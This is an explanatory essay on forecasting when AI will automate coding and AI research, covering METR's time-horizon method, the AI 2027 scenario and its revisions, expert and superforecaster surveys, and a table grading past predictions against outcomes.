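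Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of task. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled contractors to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
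2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80.

GPT-5 was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, a length called its 50 percent horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors whose times were used had never seen the projects before, so the horizon compares the agent with a new hire rather than someone who knows the work.

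AI models' time horizons have grown faster over time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR found a doubling time of about 3.6 months in its November update, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

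A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the 50 percent horizon is now 40 hours, it has to double about twice to reach a month. The 80 percent horizon is much shorter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, thought it was on track for about 6 hours by the end of the year, which leaves almost five doublings. Starting from late November 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks on these dates:

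| Doubling time | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5 months | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | September 2029 |

Requiring 80 percent success delays the date by ten months at the fastest rate and by nineteen at the slowest. Some research work would need much higher reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

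The starting point is uncertain too, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of progress, models would take more than a year to get from the bottom of that interval to the top.

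In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The dates in the table therefore apply to month-long programming projects with clear goals. The ability to do a month of research, which includes deciding what to study, could come later.

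Nobody knows how long a time horizon models would need to automate AI research. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* guessed that they would need horizons of about six months to double the pace of research inside AI companies. When METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, the best public models had horizons of about a week. Either much shorter horizons are enough to double the pace, or something besides AI caused much of the acceleration.

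The horizon could also start doubling faster. The usual reason, explained in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an agent that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One reader replied that junior programmers who get good at weeks-long projects do not automatically become good at leading years-long ones. Both arguments are plausible, but the available tasks are too short to test them.

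### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario can include factors that a trend line omits, such as AI's contribution to its own development. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

The title *AI 2027* makes the prediction sound firmer than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the year the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely. His median, the date with even odds on either side, had already moved to 2028. The median can be later than the most likely year because an event can be delayed by decades but can't happen much sooner than next year.

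The group has since revised its dates several times. In December 2025 it released a new model that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The date moved in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also decided that AI could take over coding with an 80 percent horizon of one year instead of three. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

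By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, and in the simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when AI takes over coding. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would take over coding in May 2028. If the uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring, the date would be the autumn of 2027. The group chose the lower figure because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

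METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, using several methods:

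- Assuming that AI keeps improving at the recent rate in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the full model many times and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI causes a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives February 2027. The date is later if those histories must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

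All of them now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at nearly all intellectual work before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's index, its staff's opinions or METR's report. The February date depends most on METR's estimate. If the true speed-up was only 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, the filter keeps the wrong histories. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution was smaller and these dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they call their attempt to explain their model's error highly preliminary.

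### Compounding the present speed-up

Cotra reached an even earlier date with a simpler argument. She reasoned that if AI has already doubled the pace of progress, better AI should soon make it faster still, and she wrote in November that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Compounding can easily produce a date that early. Suppose that superintelligence is six years of progress away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. These numbers are an illustration, not Cotra's:

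- If the pace stays at double, superintelligence takes 36 months.
- If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, the three stages take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 in total.
- If it doubles again after every one year's worth, the whole journey takes about 12 months.

In the last case, superintelligence would arrive less than a week later if it were ten years of progress away instead of six. The timing depends almost entirely on how soon the pace of progress doubles again, and that depends on whether harder ideas and scarce chips limit the pace.

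Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and says it depends on the acceleration compounding. She is also very uncertain about her estimate that AI multiplies researchers' labour by about 10. The estimate describes how much AI helps now, which is a weak basis for predicting how much more the next model will help.

In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought's Tom Davidson (2026) assesses two conclusions that people drew from the report. He sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Cotra's date depends on that continued acceleration, so evidence for early automation gives it only partial support.

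### What people predict when asked

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would mean that AI was progressing three times as fast. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

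They then asked people to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. Success at such projects would therefore resolve most of the disagreement between the groups about speed, but both still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. With so few people, one or two different answers could change these medians considerably.

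The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters gave each a median chance below 0.5 percent, while the experts' medians were all above 18 percent. A gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold acceleration. Most of the experts took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached roughly human level, but the superforecasters were divided about that, so part of the gap comes from the groups imagining different scenarios.

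The choice of baseline could also make the event more likely than people thought. By one reading of Epoch AI's index, AI progress had already about doubled in speed in early 2024, just after the baseline period ends. If Anthropic's pace then doubled again, it is now about four times the baseline pace. The index doesn't measure effective compute, and the pace would have to last for two years, but a threefold acceleration now looks more likely than 8 percent.

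Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed that same summer, 17 expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own. The researchers disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the team found some interviewees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and others through recommendations, so the sample probably contains a larger share of people who take the idea seriously than the field as a whole.

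In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. By this he means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30 percent for 2027. He based the estimate on public information, mainly benchmark trends, though his company benefits if investors believe it.

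Prediction platforms have given later dates for general human-level AI. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. In May, a combined estimate from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi had a median of 2031, with an 80 percent interval from 2027 to 2043. The combined median is hard to interpret because the sites ask different questions. Both forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic.

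### Forecasts that have come due

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and concluded that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

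The older record contains more failures in the other direction, with forecasters expecting AI too soon. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, according to *Katja Grace*, a wiki page about discussions on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the trend in computers to find when they would match it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven more recent public predictions. By September, five had come due and four of those had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

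The table adds forecasts by Cotra, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and by *AI 2027*, which its authors graded in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026):

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, around 2054 | A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem, in November 2026 |
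| Todd, August 2025 | 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85 percent on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
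| Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI by 2010 | Did not happen |

Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about tests and sales, and most that proved too fast were about AI replacing people. This is a reason to be cautious about using benchmark results to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Moravec was almost exactly right about computing power, which reached his 2010 figure in 2008, but computing power alone didn't produce human-level AI. Similarly, a forecaster could be right about AI's time horizons in 2028 and wrong about what AI with those time horizons can do.

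A later forecast that also compared computers with the brain may have erred in the opposite direction. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, as well as to run one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Cotra's model first predicted around 2050, then about 2040 after an update. Neither date has arrived, but Cotra's own recent arguments imply that both could be far too late.

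Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research have also been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate is about 2. If Greenblatt meant only the part that AI causes, his range is better compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived. His range was probably too low in either case, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the top of his range could still be right.

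*AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts, although most of the assessments come from its own authors. In February 2026 they judged that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and in August 70 to 90 percent as fast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI was speeding up research less than predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. In December 2025 the group had moved its forecasts to later dates, just before the evidence began to favour earlier ones.

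Todd's review covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and the ledger covers only a few high-profile predictions, so neither gives a reliable error rate. But they suggest that forecasters who discount every company prediction as hype will expect AI's performance in tests to improve more slowly than it does, and that those who accept the predictions will expect its wider effects too soon.

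### The same words for different events

Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they describe different events:

| Event | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
| No-human AI research | AI could plausibly build its own successor alone | At least 60 percent by the end of 2028 (Clark) |
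| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |

Forecasters also use the word "superintelligence" in different ways, which adds to the confusion. Tadepalli uses it for AI that matches or exceeds top experts at virtually everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also uses it for AI that can fully automate AI research, which might still be poor at law or medicine. The AI Futures Project reserves it for AI that is much better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. A person could expect the first two in 2028 and the third in 2035 without contradiction.

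Forecasts also differ in what they assume. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow it down can accept those dates and still predict later ones.

Other disagreements remain even when forecasters use the same definitions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely, though they all mean the same event and have read the same report. Tadepalli disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about the next step, from superhuman AI research to general expertise. Their model treats this step as one more stage of AI research. He finds it plausible that the step also needs data from other fields, which AI research can't quickly supply, and notes that METR's report on Anthropic has no evidence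 about this.

### What the forecasts assume about competitors

None of these forecasts varies the number of competing groups. METR measures the best models it can test, whoever makes them. The AI Futures Project simulates the leading company. *AI 2027* includes a Chinese rival about six months behind the leading American company, but it doesn't compare this scenario with one that has more or fewer developers. Neither the pilot study's main question nor Clark's estimate mentions competition.

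Rivalry still affects the forecast dates, because the trends in chips, spending and ability come from years in which several companies were racing. Anyone who extends those trends assumes that the race will continue or that its end would make no difference. A forecaster could use the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how a merger would affect the leading company's computing power, since the model now simulates how long training takes with a given number of chips. But the forecaster would have to add other groups to the model, and estimate how strongly the groups affect one another, to account for duplicated experiments, shared discoveries and the fear of falling behind.
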